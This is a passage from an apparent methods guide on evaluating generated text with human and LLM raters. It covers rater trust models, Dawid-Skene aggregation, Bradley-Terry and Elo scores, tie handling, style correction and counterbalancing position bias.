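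Gold questions made up 10% of the items. In half of them, the system replaced the model's output with a human-written reference answer, which raters should score highly. In the other half, it used a reference answer from a different item, which reads well but is almost always wrong, so it will fool a rater who only glances at it. The trust model treated the two kinds separately and flagged anyone who did badly on either, which catches people who approve or reject everything.

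The model assumes that raters fall into two groups, one more accurate than the other, and estimates each group's size and accuracy from the whole crowd. It excludes a rater only if there is at least a 99% chance that they belong to the worse group. As a simplified example, suppose 95% of raters get 97% of gold questions right and the other 5% get 25% right. A rater who gets one out of three right has an 89% chance of being in the worse group, so the model keeps them. If they get two out of six right, the chance rises to 99.9% and the model excludes them.

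In the translation evaluation with 88 raters, the researchers reviewed the gold results by hand to remove the five bad ones. They tested the model itself in a simulation based on the later part of that evaluation, which contained only two real cases. In the simulation, bad raters got up to 50% of gold questions right, and good ones got 95% to 100%:

| Gold questions answered | Bad raters caught, two-group model | Flagged raters who were bad | Bad raters caught, no prior knowledge | Flagged raters who were bad |
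|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 15% | 100% | 86% | 56% |
| 5–14 | 77% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 15 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The version with no prior knowledge started with every accuracy equally likely. It flagged most bad raters within four questions, but nearly half of those it flagged were good. The two-group model required more evidence and never flagged a good rater. The simulation was a fairly easy test, though, because no one had an accuracy between 50% and 95%. Gold pairs for X and Y are harder than a mismatched reference, and many honest raters would score in that range.

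### Preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid-Skene to the preference judgments that companies use to train language models. The data covered 10,461 pairs of answers that 227 raters had compared for helpfulness. Raters could vote for either answer or a tie. Each rater's score was the average chance of a correct vote across the three rows of their error table. The mean was 0.65, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those below 0.4 had judged very few pairs, so their low scores reflect too little data more than carelessness.

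The method also changed many results. Simply combining the votes produced ties on 12% of pairs, while Dawid-Skene produced ties on 29%. The researchers left the ties out of training and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. A model trained this way won 46.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 43.7% for ordinary training and 42.5% for training without the reliability estimates. LLM judges pick the winners on that benchmark, so the gain doesn't show that the method recovered what people prefer.

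A second dataset had no rater identities, so the researchers treated all votes in the same list position as if they came from one rater. Training still improved, but the error table for each position may combine several people's errors and can't show which of them to trust.

### Panels that include LLM judges

An LLM judge can have an error table too. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine the labels from two language models that were classifying code comments. With only two raters, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so the researchers used 400 human labels to set the starting error tables.

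If models and crowd workers rate the same texts, a method that estimates trust from agreement may give the models more weight. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared both with human coders on texts from 14 research papers. Average agreement with the coders was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were closer to the coders for 11 of the 14 papers. Giving the models more weight is sensible if the coders set the standard, but not if the company wants to know what ordinary readers like.

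The size of the panel can also hide a model's differences from people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) works out what happens when a model replaces one of k human raters. The model is then part of a fraction 2/k of all the pairs of raters, so

new disagreement = human disagreement + (2/k) × (model–human disagreement − human disagreement)

Suppose two people disagree on 30% of items, and a model disagrees with a person on 45%. Replacing one person with the model raises overall disagreement from 30% to 40% in a panel of three, but only to 33% in a panel of ten. On a large panel, a small change in agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model can stand in for a person.

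### When most raters share an error

Any method that infers trust from agreement can favor raters who share a mistake over raters who are correct. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs, the summary that reads more smoothly contains a factual error. Three raters judge by smoothness and two check the facts. The three outvote the two on those 20 pairs, so they agree with the majority 100% of the time and the fact-checkers only 80%. Dawid-Skene then counts the fact-checkers' correct answers as mistakes and gives those two raters less weight in the next round, and repeating the process makes the wrong answers look more certain.

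The votes alone aren't enough to detect the problem. With two options, reversing every answer and turning every good rater into a bad one gives a second set of answers and error tables that fits the votes equally well. Starting from a majority vote selects one of the two sets by assuming that most raters are right. In Sheshadri and Lease's simulation with an average accuracy of 55%, the majority vote was right on only 45% of items, and Dawid-Skene did no better.

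Gold answers help the method trust the accurate raters from the start. In the same simulation, supplying the correct answers for 20% of the items raised Dawid-Skene's accuracy on the rest to 75%. However, the gold items must include cases that expose the error the raters share. If the company's gold pairs contain no smooth but false summaries, the three raters will pass the gold check and keep their weight.

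Even gold can't help much if everyone is wrong about the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94% accuracy by majority vote. These reached 72%, and when they were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

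Dawid-Skene slightly reduced accuracy, to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers gave 72.2%. Across the four datasets that Kohli tested, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

Human raters seem to share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, although the estimate uses labels drawn at random from the 100 collected per question and doesn't track individual people. Kohli leaves open whether mixing people and models would make panels more independent. Agreement-based weights could easily be wrong for a mixed panel, because three similar models would outvote two people and then appear to be the most reliable raters.

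### Whether disagreement is unreliability

Like the log-odds rule, Dawid-Skene assumes that every item has a true answer, so it counts a difference in taste as an error. Suppose six of ten raters prefer short summaries and four prefer fuller ones. On 30% of the pairs, both summaries are accurate and differ only in length. On the rest, one summary is inaccurate and every rater sees which. The four will agree with the majority on 70% of pairs and the six on 100%. Dawid-Skene will then give the four less weight on every pair, including those where they judged the facts correctly.

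*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that combining votes recovers a true signal only if people have a preference and the task captures it. Some people have a stable preference, some have a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, and some have none and answer because they have to. Nobody yet has a good way to tell which of these a given vote reflects.

The estimated "true answer" changes what the language model learns, even though Huang and colleagues defend it as only a useful summary, a statistical estimate that isn't meant to force one correct answer on everyone. When their method labels a disputed pair a tie, that pair drops out of training, and when it selects a winner, the minority's choice becomes the answer the model is trained to avoid.

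Trust weights are better reserved for questions with a defensible answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons for asking raters: to extend the designers' own judgment, to provide evidence about some fact, or to let raters exercise their own authority over how the system should behave. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate qualities and treating each according to the reason that fits it. For example, a company comparing summaries could ask which one is more accurate and weight those votes by reliability, then ask which one the rater would rather read and count those votes equally.

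Some flaws are hard to classify. Leaving out the residents' objection to the bridge could be a factual failing or a matter of taste, so the company has to specify which in the instructions. A rater who fails the accuracy question may not have read the summaries at all, so the company can reasonably exclude that person's answers to both questions. But being slightly better at finding errors doesn't justify giving a rater's style judgments more weight.

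Another option is to report results by group. If 60% of raters prefer short summaries and 40% prefer fuller ones, the company learns more from those two figures than from a single winner, and it could offer both versions. Agreement between raters can help find the groups. Two raters who click at random agree on about half of the pairs, while two who both want fuller summaries agree on nearly all the pairs that differ in length. But the three raters who judged by smoothness would also agree with one another, so a consistent group could share an error rather than a preference. Gold questions with clear factual answers can help distinguish the two.

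The company can also keep the distribution of votes for each pair. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, treat this distribution as the target. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three answers, reporting only the most popular one loses information about the other 40%. They asked 32 language models to answer three sets of questions that 100 people had answered, and measured the squared difference between the two sets of proportions. The models came as close to the human distribution as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would. The company may therefore learn more about how readers divide by adding a few readers than by using a large panel of models.

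Five votes are too few to show how readers divide on a pair. If readers divide 60 to 40, five of them will still be unanimous 9% of the time. The company would need dozens of votes on each disputed pair, or it could pool the votes from pairs that differ in the same way, such as those where one summary is much longer.

A 60–40 split might occur because 60% of readers firmly prefer X's style and 40% firmly prefer Y's, or because nobody cares much and each person picks X with a 60% chance. The company can find out by showing some raters the same pair again later. Nearly everyone will repeat their choice in the first case, but only about half will in the second.

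## Pairwise rating scales and the scores computed from them

To compare two systems, a requester can show raters one text at a time and ask for a score, or show two texts side by side and ask which is better. The choice of method affects how well raters agree and sometimes which system wins.

### Scoring one text or comparing two

Suppose Dana and Ali both score two summaries of the bridge article from 1 to 5. Dana gives X's summary 5 and Y's 4. Ali is stricter and gives them 3 and 2. Both prefer X's summary, but their scores differ because each uses personal cut-offs to turn an impression into a number. Moving the cut-offs doesn't change which summary made the better impression. But if Ali had scored only X's summary and Dana only Y's, Y would have won by 4 to 3.

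The company could have every rater score both summaries and subtract one score from the other. That cancels out each rater's strictness, but a rater who gives both summaries a 4 may still think one is slightly better. Raters also score the same item differently at different times. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked people on CrowdFlower to score how positive words and short phrases were on a nine-point scale, and showed them 180 of the terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. Raters changed their score in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points, and longer intervals produced more changes.

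A pairwise comparison doesn't show whether either text is good. If X wins 60% of the time, both systems may be excellent, or both may write summaries that are unfit to publish. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) had people compare web pages returned by search engines, and added a "Bad" button for pages that were irrelevant, broken or spam. Visitors to Arena can answer "Both are bad" as well as "Tie", according to genai4a11's *chatbot arena*. The company could also ask, for each summary separately, whether it is good enough to publish.

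A win rate also depends on the opponent, so X's win rate against Y will fall if Y improves. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) warn in *ACUTE-EVAL* that scores for single texts are generally not comparable between studies either, because the first systems a rater sees influence how the rater scores the rest.

### The choices a rater gets

In a forced choice, the rater has to pick one of the two texts. Li and colleagues showed raters two whole conversations with chatbots and asked, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused that exact wording.

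Li and colleagues chose the question by testing 13 wordings on conversations where a person was clearly better than a weak chatbot. When they asked raters to suppose one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to pick the interesting one, 86.7% gave the same answer, compared with 69.6% for "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" But each wording got only about 20 answers, all about one pair of conversations, so the margin of error on that 17-point gap is about 25 points.

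Forced choice keeps raters from avoiding hard decisions, but it makes them guess when two summaries seem equally good. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, therefore let raters choose "response 1", "response 2" or "equal".

A graded pairwise scale also records the size of the difference. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) used a five-point scale on which raters could mark either translation as better or much better, or the two as about the same. Adding "slightly better" for each translation makes a seven-point scale.

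Extra points on a rating scale can identify clearer cases even when raters disagree about when to use them. Carterette and colleagues let people say that they "definitely" preferred one of two pages. When one person did so, a second person judging the same pages also said "definitely" only about 19% of the time, but chose the same page 84% of the time. When the first person expressed an ordinary preference, the second chose the same page 72% of the time.

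Magnitude estimation uses a scale with no fixed top or bottom. The rater sees a reference text with a preset number, say 100, and gives 200 to a text that seems twice as good or 50 to one that seems half as good. *RankME* (2018) combined this method with ranking by showing the competing texts together. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) applied it to 21 systems. Raters ranked five texts at a time, with ties allowed, so each ranking yielded ten pairwise comparisons.

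In best-worst scaling, raters usually see four items and pick the best and the worst. Those two answers settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times raters chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

### One overall question or several

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors and inconsistencies had only a small effect on raters' overall scores, so a single score can hide serious faults.

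In *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead asked an LLM judge three separate questions: which text is "more fluent and cohesive", which is more relevant to the context, and which is more likely to be by whoever wrote some sample texts. They gave the judge only the material needed for each question. The company could likewise hide the article when asking about fluency and show it when asking about accuracy.

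*RankME* tested this kind of separation on short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. Raters either scored naturalness, informativeness and overall quality together or scored each in a separate task, where those judging naturalness didn't see the data. On a six-point scale, separating the tasks lowered the correlation between naturalness and overall quality from 0.54 to −0.01. The correlation between informativeness and overall quality rose from 0.00 to 0.54, perhaps because raters saw the data in both of those tasks. The experiment changed both the grouping of the questions and the information on the page, so it can't show which mattered more.

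Asking several questions on one page may not be enough, because a rater who dislikes a text may find more errors in it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests that this may have happened with its raters. The questions may also need to be more concrete. In *TN-Eval* (2025), experts using a general scale rated therapy session notes written by language models as more faithful than those written by people. When they used a checklist of smaller, more objective questions, the human notes scored higher. For the bridge article, the company could ask whether the summary gets the vote, the date and the cost right.

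### From answers to scores

The simplest score is the win rate. If system X wins 60 of 80 comparisons with system Y, its win rate is 75%. Another score, for graded scales, is the mean of the answers after converting them to numbers, such as −2 for "Y much better" and 2 for "X much better".

The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a score θ, chosen so that

P(X beats Y) = e^θX / (e^θX + e^θY) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θX − θY))

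Solving for the difference gives

θX − θY = ln(P / (1 − P))

which is the same log-odds formula that sets the best trust weight. With 60 wins and 20 losses, the difference is ln(60/20) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Only differences matter, so the company can set Y's score to 0 and X's to 1.10.

For two systems, this is another way of writing the win rate. The model becomes useful with more systems, because it can estimate win rates between systems that nobody has compared directly. Suppose Y beats a third system, Z, in 40 of 60 comparisons, which puts Y's score ln 2 = 0.69 above Z's. X's score is then 1.79 above Z's, and the formula predicts that X would beat Z 86% of the time.

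When raters have compared many systems with one another, a program finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. With these scores, the formula's predicted number of wins for each system equals its observed number of wins. A system that wins every comparison has no finite score, so the company would need to add a few imaginary results, as with raters with perfect records.

Arenas often report scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. It replaces e with 10 and divides the difference by 400, so a gap of ln 3 becomes 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. The original Elo method updates the scores after each comparison:

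new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

Elo scoring counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If X and Y both start at 1,000 and the update factor K is 32, the winner of the first comparison gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The final scores depend on the order of the comparisons, so *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once gives scores that don't depend on the order.

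Small gaps on this scale mean little. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking software, two models score 1079.4 and 1078.1, each with an interval of about 7 points on either side. At those scores, the first model should win 50.2% of its comparisons with the second.

### When win rate and mean score disagree

Suppose raters find X slightly better in 60 pairs and Y much better in 40. X has a win rate of 60%, but on a scale from −2 to 2 its mean score is

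(60 × 1 − 40 × 2) / 100 = −0.2

so Y wins by the mean. Both calculations are correct. The win rate ignores how much better a summary is, while the mean assumes that "much better" is worth exactly twice as much as "slightly better". If it were worth 1.5 times as much, the mean would be zero, and anything less would put X ahead.

The company should look at the 40 pairs before choosing. If X got the outcome of the vote wrong in those and was only slightly smoother in the other 60, most publishers would want Y. If the 40 strong answers come from a few raters who call every difference "much better", the win rate is the safer guide. Either way, the company should decide which score to use before it sees the results, and publish how many answers fell on each point of the scale.

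### Ties

Suppose X wins 30 pairs, Y wins 10 and raters call the other 60 ties. Dropping the ties gives X a win rate of 30/40 = 75%. Counting each tie as half a win, as the Elo formula does, gives (30 + 30)/100 = 60%. The first figure describes only the pairs on which raters had a preference, while the second also reflects how often they had none. Reporting only the first would make the difference between X and Y look large, even though most pairs were ties.

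If raters had to choose and their guesses split evenly on the 60 ties, X would also get about 60%. But the guesses would add random error, and raters who can't decide may favor one side of the page.

A third option is to give ties their own term in the Bradley-Terry model. If a = e^θX and b = e^θY, the chances of a win for X, a win for Y and a tie are in the ratio a : b : ν√(ab), where ν sets how common ties are. In this example, a/b = 3 and ν = 60/√(30 × 10) ≈ 3.5. The score difference is still ln 3, as if the company had dropped the ties, but ν shows that raters usually saw no difference.

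### Circular preferences

Preferences are circular if X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. This can happen even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the systems X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

No single list of scores can represent such a circle. If each system beats the next in 60 of 100 comparisons, all three have 100 wins in 200, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that readers see no difference between the systems. To catch this, the company should compare the predicted win rates with the observed ones and report the pairwise results if the gap is larger than chance would explain.

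Circular preferences seem to be rare in practice. Carterette and colleagues found that when someone preferred one web page to a second and the second to a third, they also preferred the first to the third more than 99% of the time. Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots and human speakers in all 28 possible pairs and found no circles in the combined results.

### Confidence intervals when several raters judge a pair

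For the 60 wins in 80 comparisons, the standard error of the score difference is √(1/60 + 1/20) = 0.26. The 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 1.60, which corresponds to a win rate of 64% to 83%. This assumes the comparisons are independent. Li and colleagues came close to this by showing each pair of conversations only once and limiting how many pairs any rater could judge.

The company's 1,000 judgments cover only 200 pairs, and votes on the same pair tend to agree. If X gets 600 votes, the ordinary formula gives a margin of error of 3.0 percentage points, which is too small. As with a panel of judges who share errors, the votes are worth fewer independent ones. With m votes per pair and a correlation of ρ between them, the margin grows by a factor of

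√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With two options, ρ is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their kappa was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation. With ρ = 0.43, the company's margin becomes 3.0 × √2.72, or about 5.0 points, and its 1,000 votes give the same precision as about 370 independent ones.

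The company can calculate a 95% interval without estimating ρ. One way is to calculate X's share of the votes for each pair, divide the standard deviation of the 200 shares by √200 and multiply by 1.96 to get the margin of error. Another is a bootstrap, which works for any of the scores. A program draws 200 pairs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all the votes on a pair together, then recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

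Resampling the pairs accounts for the choice of articles but not the choice of raters. If the same five people judged all 200 pairs, the interval would show how their verdict might change with new articles, but not how the result might change with five other people, who might have different tastes. With a larger crowd, the company can resample raters as well as pairs.

### Experiments comparing the formats

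Song and colleagues ran one of the most careful comparisons on generated text. Professional translators judged ten pairs of translation systems, five from Chinese into English and five from English into German. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and compared two translations on the five-point scale without marking errors. The same three people judged a given translation in every format. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa:

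| | Errors, one text | Errors, side by side | Five-point comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The five-point comparison barely improved agreement, but it cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. The three formats produced the same winner in nine of the ten system pairs, and the difference in the tenth was not significant on the five-point scale. Seeing both translations mainly helped people treat them consistently. From Chinese into English, the rate at which they marked the same error in both translations rose from 27% to 68%. The translators had marked the single translations a year earlier for another project,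 so changes in their habits may explain some of the differences.

*RankME* found larger gains with a crowd. Three raters on CrowdFlower judged each of 300 texts, and the researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means that raters' scores match perfectly:

| | Six-point, together | RankME, together | Six-point, separate | RankME, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
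| Overall quality | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Splitting up the questions mattered more for ratings of overall quality than changing the scale did. Ratings of informativeness, which raters could check against the data, were already reliable on the six-point scale.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with the nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases, using the same total number of answers for each. When they split the answers into random halves and ranked the items from each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the nine-point scale. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many answers to reach 0.95. On positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the nine-point scale. This suggests that comparison helps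 most with difficult items, though four short phrases are much easier to read than four summaries.

Two studies found that people agreed more when they compared items than when they scored them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions, and comparing was also faster than scoring. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings, and comparison improved agreement most on overall quality, where the scoring instructions left more room for interpretation.

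Pairwise comparison can take longer than scoring overall, even when each judgment is faster. In Carterette and colleagues' experiment, six Microsoft employees took a median of 2.9 seconds to compare two web pages and 6.3 seconds to score one on a five-point scale. They also agreed more often when comparing, on about 76% of preferences against 66% when the researchers derived preferences from the scores and broke ties at random. But 15 pages make 105 pairs, and even with a sorting method and the "Bad" button, ranking them took about 40 comparisons. At the median speeds, that is nearly two minutes, while scoring all 15 takes about a minute and a half.

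Evidence is mixed on whether forced choices or scores better distinguish chatbots. Li and colleagues compared forced choices with earlier studies that had used scores. On one set of conversations, forced choice found 8 significant differences between systems and scoring found 6. On another, where raters judged how engaging the chatbots were, scoring found 5 of 9 and forced choice found 3. Forced choice found all 9 when raters read conversations each chatbot had with itself, but one chatbot behaved so oddly in those that it fell sharply in the ranking. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) found that comparing replies turn by turn was good at detecting changes in quality during a conversation, and that scoring one chatbot at a time worked well for similar models that differed slightly in quality, such as two sizes of the same model.

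Scores and pairwise choices can also produce different winners. Bansal and colleagues collected both for the same 500 pairs of answers, with scores from 1 to 7. The two formats matched on only 41% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format but not the other, and the formats produced opposite winners on 14% of pairs. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, since even two sets of pairwise choices matched only 63% of the time.

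The format then affected a comparison of two systems, one trained on pairwise choices and the other on scores. When people compared each system's answers with a reference model's, the first system won 45.1% of the time and the second 39.2%, a lead of 5.9 points. When people scored the answers one at a time, the second system led by 0.7 points, which is too little to mean much.

### Length and style

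Raters may prefer a text for its length or polish, even if it is wrong. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length and adding factual or language errors. Crowd raters on Mechanical Turk and a group of 20 experts compared the answers. These are some of the resulting Elo scores:

| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
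| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowd's scores imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time, while the experts' scores imply that the correct one would win 69% of the time. All the crowd raters had completed at least 5,000 tasks with a 99% success rate, and the page made them wait 20 seconds before answering, but they seldom checked facts. Asking them separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language brought no significant improvement. However, they had no source to check the answers against, and the company's raters will have the article.

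Length can also matter because longer texts contain more. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) studied which features predict people's choices between long answers to questions. In a sample of 5,074 pairs, coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, while factuality had a moderate effect. Many of these preferences came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where readers don't compare two answers side by side. Bansal and colleagues found no difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers, but they had capped the length of all the answers.

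Arenas now try to correct for style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model:

ln(odds that X beats Y) = θX − θY + β × (difference in style)

The program estimates β and the scores together from the votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that launched Arena, began with four features: length and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI, which runs a rival arena, also corrects for loading time (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025).

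Suppose X writes the longer summary in 80 of 100 pairs and wins 56 of those, or 70%. In the other 20, where Y's is longer, X wins 6, or 30%. X's overall win rate is 62%. If the style term is 1 when X's summary is longer and −1 when it is shorter, the model has to satisfy

- θX − θY + β = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85
- θX − θY − β = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85

so θX − θY = 0 and β = 0.85. In this model, X's whole lead comes from length, and at equal lengths the two systems would each win half the time.

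*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied the same idea to a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a baseline's. It predicts what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. The correction raised the benchmark's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena did not yet correct for style, so length could also have influenced the votes behind its ranking.

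These corrections can remove real differences in quality. If X's summaries are longer because they include the residents' objection to the bridge, readers may prefer them for including it, but the model will still attribute the preference to length. Similarly, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) notes that a cheerful answer may also be a better one, and that votes alone can't separate the effects of tone and quality. For a company that controls both systems, it is simpler to give them the same word limit before collecting ratings.

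## Showing each pair in both orders

Position bias is the tendency to favor a text because of where or when it appears. Raters who see two summaries side by side may favor the left or the right one. Raters who read one summary and then the other may favor the first (a primacy effect) or the second (a recency effect).

Market researchers noticed order effects long before anyone compared computer-written text. In a typical taste test, people try two products in turn, with a cracker or some water in between, and say which they prefer. *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, a paper from the research firm Ipsos, cites Day as reporting order effects in such tests in 1969. It also cites Payne, who found in 1951 that people chose an answer option more often when it was near the top of a list (by an average of six percentage points) or near the bottom (by two) than when it was in the middle.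 Reynolds (2013), in *Understanding the Order Effects in Sequential Monadic Product Tests*, analyzed 22 tests in which consumers evaluated two products and described a "second position effect". No single correction fits all these tasks, so requesters usually balance the order instead.

### How the bias cancels

Suppose X would win a share p of judgments if position had no effect, and that coming first adds δ to a summary's chance of being chosen. X's share is then p + δ when it comes first and p − δ when it comes second. If half of the judgments use each order, the average is

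[(p + δ) + (p − δ)] / 2 = p

and half the difference between the two shares is δ. For example, if X wins 68% of judgments when it comes first and 52% when it comes second, p is 60% and δ is 8 percentage points.

Blunch (1984) argued in *Position Bias in Multiple-Choice Questions* that rotating the options in a survey does not eliminate position bias. This is consistent with the algebra, in which each rater is as biased as before but the bias now helps X and Y equally.

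If X comes first in a fraction f of the judgments, its overall share is p + (2f − 1)δ. A company that always put X first would report 68% when X should get 60%.

With 1,000 independent judgments, the estimates of δ and the win rate both have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the company would notice a bias of 8 points but could easily miss one of 2 points. It would need about 9,200 judgments to measure δ to within 1 point. However, it can cancel the bias without knowing its size.

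### Random order for each judgment

The simplest design picks the order at random each time. Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) did this in *RANKGEN*. They asked English teachers and writers to compare 200 pairs of computer-written continuations of a passage, with three people judging each pair. *Compare without Despair* (2024) describes the same approach with 30 raters on Mechanical Turk, who read an article or a dialogue and compared five pairs of summaries of it.

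Randomizing the order adds nothing to the cost of a study and works well when there are many judgments. In 1,000 judgments, X will usually come first between 47% and 53% of the time. With δ at 8 points, that imbalance shifts X's share by at most half a point. In 40 judgments, the imbalance could shift it by 2.5 points.

Individual pairs are less well protected against position bias. If five raters judge each pair, all five will see the same order for one pair in 16, or about 12 of the company's 200. A strong preference for X on one of those pairs might be due entirely to X's position.

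Random order also lets the company check each rater. X comes first in about half the pairs, so someone who reads the summaries should choose the first one about half the time, however strongly they prefer X. A rater who picks the first summary in 45 of 50 pairs almost certainly has a habit of choosing whichever comes first. Picking it in 30 of 50 could easily be luck, so this check finds only strong habits unless raters judge many pairs.

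### Exact counterbalancing across raters

The company can remove the chance imbalance by fixing the orders in advance. It makes two lists of the 200 pairs. In one list, X comes first in pairs 1 to 100 and second in the rest. The other list reverses the order within every pair. Half of the raters get each list, and the software shuffles the sequence of pairs for each rater.

This is better than always showing X first to one group of raters and Y first to the other. The totals would still balance, but the company could no longer check individual raters, because someone in the first group who always chose the first summary might be clicking without reading or might prefer X.

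Five raters can't split evenly between the two orders. The company can use four or six per pair instead, or keep five and show X first to three raters on half of the pairs and to two on the other half. When the platform removes a rater for failing gold questions, the replacement should see the pairs in the same orders as the removed rater.

Stopping early can also upset the balance. Suppose summaries X and Y are equally good, δ is 10 points, and the platform stops collecting judgments if the first two raters agree. If both raters see X first, they agree on X 36% of the time and on Y 16% of the time. If one sees X first and the other sees Y first, they agree on each summary 24% of the time. The first two raters should therefore see opposite orders.

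With either design, the company can estimate the average bias but can't tell whether a particular rater would have changed their answer on a particular pair.

### The same rater sees both orders

To find that out, the company has to show the same person the pair twice. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, count a judgment as biased by order if the evaluator picks the same position both times. The results separate kinds of rater that look alike in a single round:

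| Rater | Same summary both times | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a firm preference | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Always clicks on the first | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An evaluator with no position bias can still pick the same position twice by guessing, so Koo and colleagues compare how often each evaluator does this with the rate that random choices would produce.

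*Measuring Simple Preferences* analyzes blind product tests in which people compare the same products more than once, and separates their ability to tell two products apart from their preference between them.

The main drawback is that each pair needs twice as many judgments. With five raters per order, 1,000 judgments cover 100 pairs instead of 200, which makes the comparison of X and Y less precise.

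A rater who has already read that the council approved a €12 million bridge may also recognize the pair when it returns in reverse order and repeat the earlier answer to seem consistent, which would hide position bias. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 3,200 pairs of translations into Chinese. They chose not to study position bias in these raters because they worried that people shown the same pairs in reverse would remember the sentences or their earlier judgments.

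This objection applies only when the same people see both orders. Gao and colleagues could have estimated their raters' average bias by showing each pair in one order to some raters and in the other order to others, so that no rater had an earlier showing to remember. A long gap between the two showings also helps, such as the 40 or more items that Graham and colleagues used.

A cheaper compromise is to repeat only some of the pairs. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. They showed each model's output as Response A as often as Response B, and repeated 10% of the pairs with the order reversed. For the company, repeating 20 of its 200 pairs with all five raters would take 100 extra judgments.

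### Reversing graded answers

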